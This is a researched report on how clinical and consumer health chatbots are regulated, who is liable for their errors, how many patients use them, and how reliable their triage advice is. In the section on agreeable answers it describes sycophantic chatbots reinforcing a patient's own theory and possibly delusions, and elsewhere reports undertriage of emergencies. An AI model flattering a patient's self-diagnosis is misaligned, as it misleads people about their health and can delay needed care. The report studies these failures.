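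The Act still lets AI draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. A therapist who approves plans without reading them closely would defeat the purpose of the review, and an inspector would have trouble detecting this from the signature. The Act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on delegation would not bind Helen's doctor.

California has passed narrower rules. Under Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, an AI tool used by a health insurer may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. Assembly Bill 489, in effect since January 2026, bars companies from using titles or phrases that falsely imply an AI system's advice comes from a licensed professional, such as a doctor or nurse. The law does not cover whether the advice is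 correct.

China's 2022 trial rules for online diagnosis and treatment forbid AI software from impersonating or replacing the doctor, and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. A model can still help the doctor reach a decision, but if she signs a model's draft prescription without reading it, the prescription has in effect been generated automatically.

### Utah lets a system renew prescriptions

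Utah is testing the opposite approach in a pilot that began in January 2026. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company under an agreement, and has done so for Doctronic, a health technology company. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a system that renews existing prescriptions from licensed providers for 30, 60 or 90 days.

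*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a system that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Its safeguards include automatic escalation. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and after that it can decide routine renewals on its own.

Renewing a prescription can be harder than it looks. If Helen asked for more blood pressure tablets, renewing them might be reasonable, but a doctor should also hear about her new breathlessness. A system would need to ask about new symptoms and recognize that hers mattered.

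After five months, the state reported that the clinicians who reviewed the system's recommendations agreed with them in most cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because agreement does not measure patient outcomes. Clinicians who saw a recommendation before deciding may also have deferred to it, and this automation bias could make the system look safer than it is.

The state has also considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the benefits of access with the information that US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. That baseline is fair, since a clinician who renews a prescription may not see the full record either. But a doctor who has treated Helen for years may remember things about her that a new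 system has no access to.

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones. Software that renews a prescription without a clinician does not qualify for the FDA's decision-support exemption, because that exemption requires a professional to review the recommendation.

The rules differ both in what they control and in what they leave open.

| Rule | What it mainly controls | What it leaves open |
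| --- | --- | --- |
| US decision-support exemption | The product | Whether clinicians actually check an exempt tool |
| UK guidance on scribes | The product, by its intended purpose | Omissions in summaries from scribes that are not devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The product, with some duties for the organization using it | Whether awareness changes what clinicians do |
| Illinois therapy law | The professional and the task | Use by physicians |
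| California insurance law | The task | How closely the human reviewer reads the AI's recommendation |
| California law on titles | How a product presents itself | The quality of its advice |
| China's online care rules | The task | How much of a prescription a model may draft |
| Utah's pilot | The task, which it opens to AI | Safety after physicians stop reviewing |

### Who is liable when the clinician accepts wrong advice?

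Meeting these rules does not determine who must compensate an injured patient. In the US, state law mainly governs malpractice. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, issued a statement in 2026 that gives unusually detailed guidance on English law. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Clyde & Co, applies that guidance to clinical negligence.

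An AI system has no legal personality, so Helen could not sue the model. A court would probably judge her doctor by the *Bolam* test, which asks whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did. Under a later case, *Bolitho*, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis. If the doctor accepted the model's suggestion of asthma and ignored Helen's swollen ankles, the suggestion would be a poor defense. Helen would still have to prove that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm.

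If the doctor checked the advice reasonably and still could not have spotted the error, the doctor may not have been negligent, and Helen's claim could fail. She might then bring a claim against the developer. But the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is poorly suited to standalone software, and Clyde & Co conclude that a chatbot used by a clinician may not count as a product, though radiology equipment with built-in AI might. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review the definition of a product.

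The EU's new product liability directive defines software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. This may make it easier to claim against a developer, but the directive does not specify how to divide responsibility between a developer, a hospital and a doctor. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), a July joint opinion by the Comité de Bioética de España and its Portuguese and Italian counterparts, still describes both moral responsibility and legal liability as uncertain.

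NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that claims against the treating NHS organization are "far more likely" than claims against developers. An NHS hospital trust cannot transfer its duty of care to a supplier, though it may later recover money from one if its contract allows.

Doctors' indemnity cover can depend on keeping the model in a supporting role. The Medical Protection Society, which provides such cover, helps members with matters arising from AI only if a human remains the decision-maker. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the society also objects to doctors automatically being held liable for tools that others developed or supplied. Both positions are reasonable, but a doctor who keeps the final decision, as her cover requires, is easier to blame.

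English negligence law can penalize clinicians for relying too little on AI as well as too much. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who could face criticism for not using an AI system that is effective at finding tumors. NHS Resolution advises organizations to record which version of a tool they used and why clinicians followed or overrode it. Clyde & Co suggest that clinicians also record their prompts.

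### Why patients' own chatbots often escape

Most of these rules depend on a product's medical purpose or a professional's license, and a general-purpose chatbot like the one Helen uses at home usually has neither.

In the US, Helen's chatbot may escape regulation without passing any test, while her doctor's tool must pass a four-part test to escape it, even though a trained person reads the tool's output. The FDA reserves its decision-support exemption for software that advises health professionals, so software meant to give patients medical recommendations is a device. In principle, this is stricter than the treatment of the doctor's tool. But a company that sells a general assistant can argue that it never intended the product for diagnosis, and the FDA has policies of not enforcing device requirements for some patient software.

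Other laws have similar gaps. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and asking a general chatbot about breathlessness does not by itself make it one. Illinois bans companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional, but exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. China's rules on online care apply to medical providers, not to a general assistant that someone consults privately.

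A company can lose this protection through its own marketing. By the MHRA's reasoning about scribes, a general disclaimer would not protect a chatbot if its maker advertised it for diagnosing disease. The agency also expects makers to reduce foreseeable misuse through design before relying on warnings. That could matter for chatbots with dedicated health features, because their makers should expect people to ask about symptoms.

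Extending device law to every chatbot that answers a health question would also create problems. The MHRA does not treat a digital copy of a medical textbook as a device, and patients could look up much of what they ask a chatbot in such a book. Helen's question is different because the chatbot applies general knowledge to her symptoms and tells her how soon to see a doctor. A rule based on that function would cover her conversation but not the textbook. However, a regulator would have to enforce it on a product that can switch between general information and advice on a patient's symptoms within a single reply. The UK commission has recommended updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when it covers software and AI.

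## How many patients ask a chatbot before seeing a clinician?

One in four US adults has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026). West Health, a nonprofit that works on healthcare costs, and the polling company Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between October 27 and December 22, 2025. Among people who had used AI this way in the past 30 days, 59% said they did so because they prefer to research on their own before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they prefer to do so afterwards. Fourteen percent said AI advice had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen.

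The 59% is a share of recent users, equal to at most about 15% of all adults, and it measures a reason for using AI, not the number of appointments that follow a chat. Two other polls give similar figures for a slightly different use, deciding whether to go to a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 15% of adults use chatbots to help with this decision, based on a June 2026 survey for the Pew Research Center. The health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 16% had used AI for it in the past year. A fair estimate is that about one American adult in seven consults a chatbot before a visit or about whether to make one. The share is nearer one in four if it includes everyone who asks what is causing their symptoms, as Helen did.

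### Why the polls disagree

Most of the recent polls found that between a quarter and a third of US adults use chatbots for some health purpose. KFF found that 32% had done so in the past year. *The tortoise and the hare of care*, from the digital health investment and advisory firm Rock Health, also gives 32%, double the share of a year earlier. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025), from the research organization NORC, reports 27%.

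YouGov found that only 8% of Americans turn to AI first. In June 2025, Verasight randomly split 1,000 adults into two halves and asked each about health use of a differently named tool in the past year. *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% had used an "artificial intelligence tool", and *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions* reports that 49% had used a "large language model", so the name made little difference.

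| Survey | Date | Adults asked | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight | June 2025 | 490 and 510 | Any health use in the past year | 52% and 49% |
| Burke-Garcia (NORC) | October 2025 | 1,096 | At least once, ever | 27% |
| West Health and Gallup | October to December 2025 | 5,660 | "Have used", with no period given | 25% |
| Rock Health | December 2025 | 8,000 | Ever, for at least one of four kinds of health information | 32% |
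| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever, for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| YouGov | July 2026 | 2,494 | Turned to AI first in the past three months | 8% |

Verasight's figures are probably high because of the answer options it offered. About a fifth of each half had used AI for health only once or twice in the year, and people may forget or discount such occasional use when a pollster asks for a yes or no. The figures for regular use are much closer. Verasight found that 15% to 17% of adults used AI for health at least weekly, while Rock Health's figures, from six months later, work out at about 20%.

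EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* reports from an October 2025 Pew survey that 7% of adults used chatbots often or extremely often for health information, while 59% never did. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same survey that about two in ten did so at least sometimes. The share of users is therefore 7%, about 20% or about 40%, depending on how often someone must ask to count as a user. Pew's later figure of 34% came from a list of eight specific reasons, which may have helped people remember, so it can't be read as growth since October.

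Search engines make the count even less certain. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Gallup's account of its survey, reports that among people who had recently used AI for health, 61% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT and 55% had used AI built into web search. KFF asked about search engines separately and found that 68% of adults had used one for health in the past year. Some of them probably read an AI summary at the top of the page without thinking of it as AI.

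Polls that repeat a question give the best evidence of growth. A second KFF poll (2026) of 2,480 adults in May found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes much larger numbers because it counts users worldwide. In January 2026, its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of the company's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly count at more than 230 million in June, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put it at more than 300 million five weeks later. The January count covered "healthcare" and the June count "health and wellness", so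 part of the rise may come from a broader definition. The totals also include people asking about insurance or exercise, many of whom have no reason to see a clinician.

### What people ask, and who they are

Many users ask chatbots questions they would otherwise take to a doctor. Among the AI users Rock Health surveyed, 59% had asked about treatments for a diagnosis, 56% for a diagnosis based on their symptoms, and 55% about prescription drugs or side effects. West Health found that questions about nutrition and exercise were as common as questions about physical symptoms.

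Patients also commonly ask chatbots about test results. KFF found that 19% of all adults had used AI in the past year to explain a test, a lab result or a diagnosis. Among people who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they had received results before they could discuss them with a provider. In these cases the patient has already seen a clinician and uses the chatbot while waiting to talk to one again.

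Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 32% of those aged 50 to 64, Helen's age group, and 17% of those aged 65 and over. A year earlier, a University of Michigan poll, *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025), put the figure for everyone aged 50 and over at 14%, although the questions differed. In the Pew survey, 29% of White adults used chatbots for health, compared with 35% of Black, 39% of Hispanic and 56% of Asian adults. The Asian sample represents only English speakers.

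The polls conflict on income. Pew's figures are 48% for upper-income and 28% for lower-income adults, whereas Rock Health found no meaningful difference. Rock Health surveyed people online and in English, so it may have missed poorer adults who are rarely online. That can't fully explain the conflict, because KFF interviewed some people by phone in May and still found that about three in ten people in each income group reported monthly use.

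### Convenience, cost and waiting

Speed is the most common reason for asking a chatbot. In West Health's survey, 71% of recent users wanted answers quickly, and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. Fewer said they did not want to pay for a visit (27%), had no time to make an appointment (21%), could not reach a provider (16%) or were unable to pay (14%). Among the users KFF surveyed, 65% gave speed as a major reason, 19% the cost of a provider, and 18% the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment.

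OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. This is weaker evidence of unmet need than it sounds, because 15 of every 24 hours fall outside that window and many people are at work during the rest.

Lack of time and lack of access can also be hard to separate. Swenson and Sanders describe Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who has a doctor but sometimes works 70 hours a week. She uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment or she can keep an eye on it.

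For some groups, though, cost and access matter a great deal. Among recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% told Gallup they had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 cited not having a provider or not being able to get an appointment as a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Proposals to keep models in a supporting role assume that a clinician is involved, which may not be true for these patients.

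### Visits made and visits skipped

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health still see a clinician. In West Health's survey, 84% of recent users had seen a provider. KFF found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Young adults were less likely to follow up. According to KFF, 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health, and more than half of them (21% of all adults under 30) had not followed up.

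Many of those people didn't need to see a clinician, since a question about diet rarely calls for an appointment. West Health's 14% is more informative because it covers only people who would otherwise have seen a provider. But its projection to "roughly 14 million Americans" is doubtful. About 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, according to the survey, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The true figure would be lower if some of the 66 million had not used AI in the past 30 days. Swenson and Sanders treat the whole group as past-month users, but Gallup's own account doesn't specify a period.

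The survey also doesn't show how many of the skipped visits were needed. Some probably weren't, and 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. But it is hard for patients to judge whether care is unnecessary. If a chatbot had persuaded Helen that she was just unfit, she might have believed she had avoided an unnecessary appointment.

Chatbots also lead some people to see clinicians. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 403 adults in Saudi Arabia who had used generative AI for health. Of the respondents, 27.5% often or almost always used it before contacting a provider. AI's reassurance had led 22.3% to postpone a visit, and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. These shares are similar, but the patients may be very different, and an extra visit for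 a headache doesn't make up for delayed treatment of a heart attack. Nearly a fifth of the respondents worked in healthcare. The researchers recruited through social media and excluded people who had not used AI, so their results can't be used to estimate how common these behaviours are among Saudi adults.

Rock Health found that AI users in the US used every kind of care it asked about more than non-users did, even though the two groups reported similar health. This fits the view that most people use chatbots in addition to ordinary care. It doesn't show that chatbots cause more visits, because people who take a close interest in their health may do more of both.

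Some users also act on their own. After consulting a chatbot, 32% of users in Rock Health's survey had tried a new health behavior and 18% had adjusted their medication, while 40% had contacted a provider. Some of those who adjusted their medication may have done so with a doctor's agreement. That difference matters for a patient like Helen, who takes tablets for high blood pressure.

### Chatbots that can read medical records

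Until recently, patients who wanted a chatbot to consider their medical history had to type it in or upload documents. By early 2026, 13% of US adults had given an AI tool personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, according to KFF. New products make sharing this information much easier. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated health service (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). It tested the service with a limited group and began offering it to adults across the US on July 23. Users can connect Apple Health and records from supported hospital systems, and ChatGPT can then compare a new result with earlier ones or summarize what has changed since the last appointment.

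Other companies offer similar tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* notes that Anthropic's Claude can connect to some users' records and that Epic, which makes medical record software, has built its own assistant. Rock Health describes a tool from Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, that shows patients how their test results have changed over time.

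A patient who has used several hospitals could therefore arrive with a fuller summary of her history than her doctor has available. The record still has gaps, and OpenAI warns that it may list drugs the patient no longer takes. A chatbot connected to Helen's record would have information about her blood pressure tablets, but probably not about her swollen ankles or the ibuprofen she buys without a prescription, unless it prompted her for it.

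OpenAI executives told reporters that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment and described it as a help in preparing for appointments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The surveys show that many people use chatbots for diagnosis anyway. The July version makes it harder to keep health questions separate from other conversations. OpenAI found that more than 70% of health conversations among its early testers took place outside the dedicated health area, so it now lets ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

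Brad Malin, a biomedical informatics professor at Vanderbilt University, says that patients who upload health data to a chatbot give up the protections of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that companies can change their own privacy terms. OpenAI says it does not use health records that users connect to train its foundation models or target advertising. If a user disconnects a source, the company deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in the chat history remains until the user deletes those conversations.

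## How reliable is the advice patients get, and do they trust it too much?

Language models often name the right illness when researchers give them a full description of a case, but people who use the same models to work out what is wrong do much worse.

The main evidence on the reliability of this advice is a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults, which Bean, Payne and colleagues published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Payne and Bean also wrote the proposal that AI should be a secretary and not a physician, and the experiment's results help explain their caution.

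Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

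When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the model users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases. It was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions.

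The models are now old, and the NHS website is a strong alternative that many countries lack. But the gap in performance between the models alone and the people using them is too large to attribute to weak medical knowledge in the models.

### Where the information went missing

| Model | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned in a conversation with a participant |
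| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some participants didn't give the model all the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message was incomplete. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later.

More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions as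 a whole.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on a scenario did not predict how well real people had done on it. A developer who tests a health chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works for real ones.

### Wrong answers, incomplete questions and misread advice

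A patient can end up with bad advice in several ways, and a better model does not fix all of them.

Sometimes the advice is wrong. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes whose blood results met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. The patient had supplied all the necessary information, but in 5 of 16 versions of the case, OpenAI's health chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In one of those five, it gave this advice even though its reply described the results as fitting early or mild ketoacidosis.

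Sometimes a model gives a reasonable answer to an incomplete question. One of Bean's participants, whose scenario was gallstones, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Those details point to gallstones, and without them a list of more common causes would be a sensible reply. Doctors get such details by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. A patient who types a few lines into a chatbot skips this step unless the chatbot asks the questions.

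Patients can also misapply correct advice. Suppose Helen's chatbot tells her to see a doctor within the week, or the same day if her ankles swell. Her ankles are swollen, but she blames the warm weather and waits instead of seeing a doctor that day.

These failures can overlap. Two of Bean's participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That participant got advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail clearly mattered, but the second answer was wrong even without it, because the symptoms both participants reported can also mean meningitis.

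A more capable model should give fewer wrong answers. When a patient's question is incomplete, the model needs to ask for the missing details, as a doctor would. Misread advice is the hardest problem to fix by changing the model, because the patient makes the mistake after the model has answered.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, within days of its launch. They used 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played the symptoms down. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (51.6%), it recommended less urgent care than the doctors who set the standard.

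The 51.6% that made headlines comes from 64 responses about only two conditions: the chatbot undertriaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. When the researchers later added stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. A peer reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues also noted that the 16 versions seldom changed the outcome, so the test was effectively much smaller than its 960 responses suggest. The 51.6% mostly reflects asthma and is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

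The chatbot also made the opposite error. When the patient could safely have stayed at home, it recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of responses, but never recommended going to the emergency department.

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to a crisis line, but the banner is unreliable because adding a few laboratory values to a message can stop it from appearing. This may be the most worrying result. In one scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included test results and vital signs. Across seven scenarios and 224 responses, it appeared 41 times. These counts cover only the banner, not the advice in the text.

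OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading and did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold. Her objection had some merit, because the prompt told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers argued instead that the true error rate is probably higher, because real patients write less clearly than doctors do, but neither side had data from real use.

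Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested both arguments in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the original cases through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the cases in a patient's words without changing the facts, and let the models answer either with a letter or in free text. The table shows how often the models chose the emergency department. It gives ranges because two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers and sometimes disagreed.

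| Case | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 to 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 to 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The undertriage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered patient-style messages freely, and 21% when they answered the same messages by choosing a letter. The free answers were less alarming than their 50% rate, because all those counted as undertriage told the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many also set conditions. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models usually told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately,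 and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of the free answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. So the headline rate partly reflects how the researchers asked for the answer and partly reflects a disagreement among doctors, though this was only one doctor and a small sample. Conditional advice also depends on the patient doing the check and reading the result correctly, which is where Helen went wrong with her ankles.

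### Which failures have shrunk?

The clearest improvement is in asthma cases that included measurements. ChatGPT Health, which ran on a small version of GPT-5, undertriaged these in 13 of 16 responses, while the six models in the later study triaged them correctly every time with the same kind of prompt. Asthma cases described by symptoms alone were still a problem in every format. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with the six models averaging 81.8% on the 60 original cases, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions.

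Results on real patients' messages look better. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports no severe undertriage by the selected leading models. But the test set contained only 26 emergencies, and a model that makes no mistakes in 26 cases could still have a true error rate of about one in nine. No clinicians checked the labels.

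OpenAI has reported that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's health answers above answers written by other physicians, including for accuracy and completeness, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The newsletter suggests that the ratings probably measure good communication more than clinical reasoning. That doubt is reasonable, but good communication matters a lot to patients, who lose much of what a model tells them.

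None of these tests included a person trying to use the advice. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, so they had little room to improve at that task and more room to improve in conversation with patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of free answers asked the patient at least one direct question, but their study ended before anyone could reply. They think the most important missing experiment in the field is a test in which the model gets scripted answers to its questions. Repeating Bean's trial with current models would be even more informative, since real patients don't follow a script.

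### Do people trust wrong answers?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Lay readers then saw a mix of doctors' answers and AI answers of both kinds. They identified the source correctly about half the time, as they would have by guessing.

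In a second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing where they came from.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 |

Participants in the study, which later appeared in *NEJM AI*, rated low-accuracy AI answers as trustworthy as doctors' answers. This is often taken to show that people trust bad AI advice as much as a doctor's, but the doctors' answers were a weak standard. They were short forum replies, some of them garbled, and six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the physicians had rated only "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were wrong.

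The comparison between the accurate and inaccurate AI answers is more useful. Readers accepted nearly all the answers in both sets. GPT-3 is long obsolete and newer models make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to think lay readers find the remaining mistakes easier to spot.

People still seem to trust doctors more than chatbots. In a third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, readers trusted accurate AI answers more when a label said that a doctor had written them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, describes experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, though these mostly measured intentions. In Rock Health's survey, 56% of people who used AI for health trusted health information from chatbots, and 85% trusted it from clinicians.

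Patients' trust may not be too high on average, but it hardly changes with the quality of the answer, so the same person is likely to rely on some answers too much and others too little. Bean's participants showed signs of both. They often left out a correct condition that the model had mentioned, but those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done no better than that group.

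### Why patients can't check as a clinician can

If a model suggests that Helen has asthma, she has only her symptoms and the text on the screen to judge it by. Her doctor can also listen to her chest, look at her ankles and order a blood test, and knows which other conditions a good answer would have to rule out.

Helen can look elsewhere. Rock Health found that 42% of users searched for more information after consulting a chatbot, which was the most common next step. The control group's results in Bean's experiment suggest that a good public website is worth visiting. But a search tends to start from the chatbot's answer. If Helen looks up asthma, she will read that it causes breathlessness, which will seem to confirm the diagnosis even though heart failure causes breathlessness too.

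Some patients can check a model's advice, however. One of Bean's participants noticed that the model had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right answer. Another held back some details and used them later to test the model's suggestions, much as a doctor might. But others relied on the model's tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

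### Agreeable answers

A patient who already has a theory can unintentionally get a chatbot to support it. Several of Bean's participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed the range of useful answers the model could give. If Helen asks whether she might just be unfit, a model can truthfully answer yes. A sycophantic model also emphasizes the evidence for her theory, and each reply makes it feel better established although nobody has examined her.

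The direct evidence for this is limited. In the ChatGPT Health test, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they had not. The shifts were mostly toward less urgent care. But two levels of urgency were acceptable in each borderline case, and in clear-cut cases such remarks did not increase undertriage.

There are more reports from psychiatry, but equally little proof. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,200 psychologists in which 30% had patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves before seeking help. It also cites a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, though the survey's investigators thought flattery might partly explain this. The most serious concern is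 that an agreeable chatbot could reinforce delusions. One review collected 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use, but case reports can't show whether the chatbot caused the illness, worsened it or had no effect on it.

### Anxiety, delay and the benefits

Search engines have a reputation for making people anxious. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* explains that search results can highlight severe or unlikely conditions, whereas a chatbot can fit its explanation to the details a person supplies. It is not established whether this makes people calmer. ChatGPT Health tends to send well people to the doctor, which could cause needless worry, but Bean's participants did not rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent after using a model. However, they were only playing patients, so they had no symptoms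 of their own to worry about.

The evidence that AI advice delays care is also weak. Some people say in polls that AI led them to skip or postpone a visit, but the polls don't track what happened to them afterward. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies of patient-facing tools, and all four tools used fixed rules instead of a language model. In Bean's trial, both the chatbot users and the control group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, so many people who wait too long after asking a chatbot might have waited anyway.

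For the same reason, a chatbot can bring some people to care earlier. Judging by the test, someone who describes a stroke to ChatGPT Health without recognizing it will be told it is an emergency. This matters most at night or when people have no regular doctor, because they may otherwise have to guess.

The best-supported benefit of language models is that they help patients understand medical information. Shekar's readers found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors', scoring them about 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0. *The use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Nuccetelli, Gabellone and colleagues, 2025), a review of 120 studies published up to May 2024, also found that language models helped patients understand their health and feel more in control of their care, though many of those studies measured opinions. However, Shekar's readers understood the inaccurate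 AI answers almost as well as the accurate ones.

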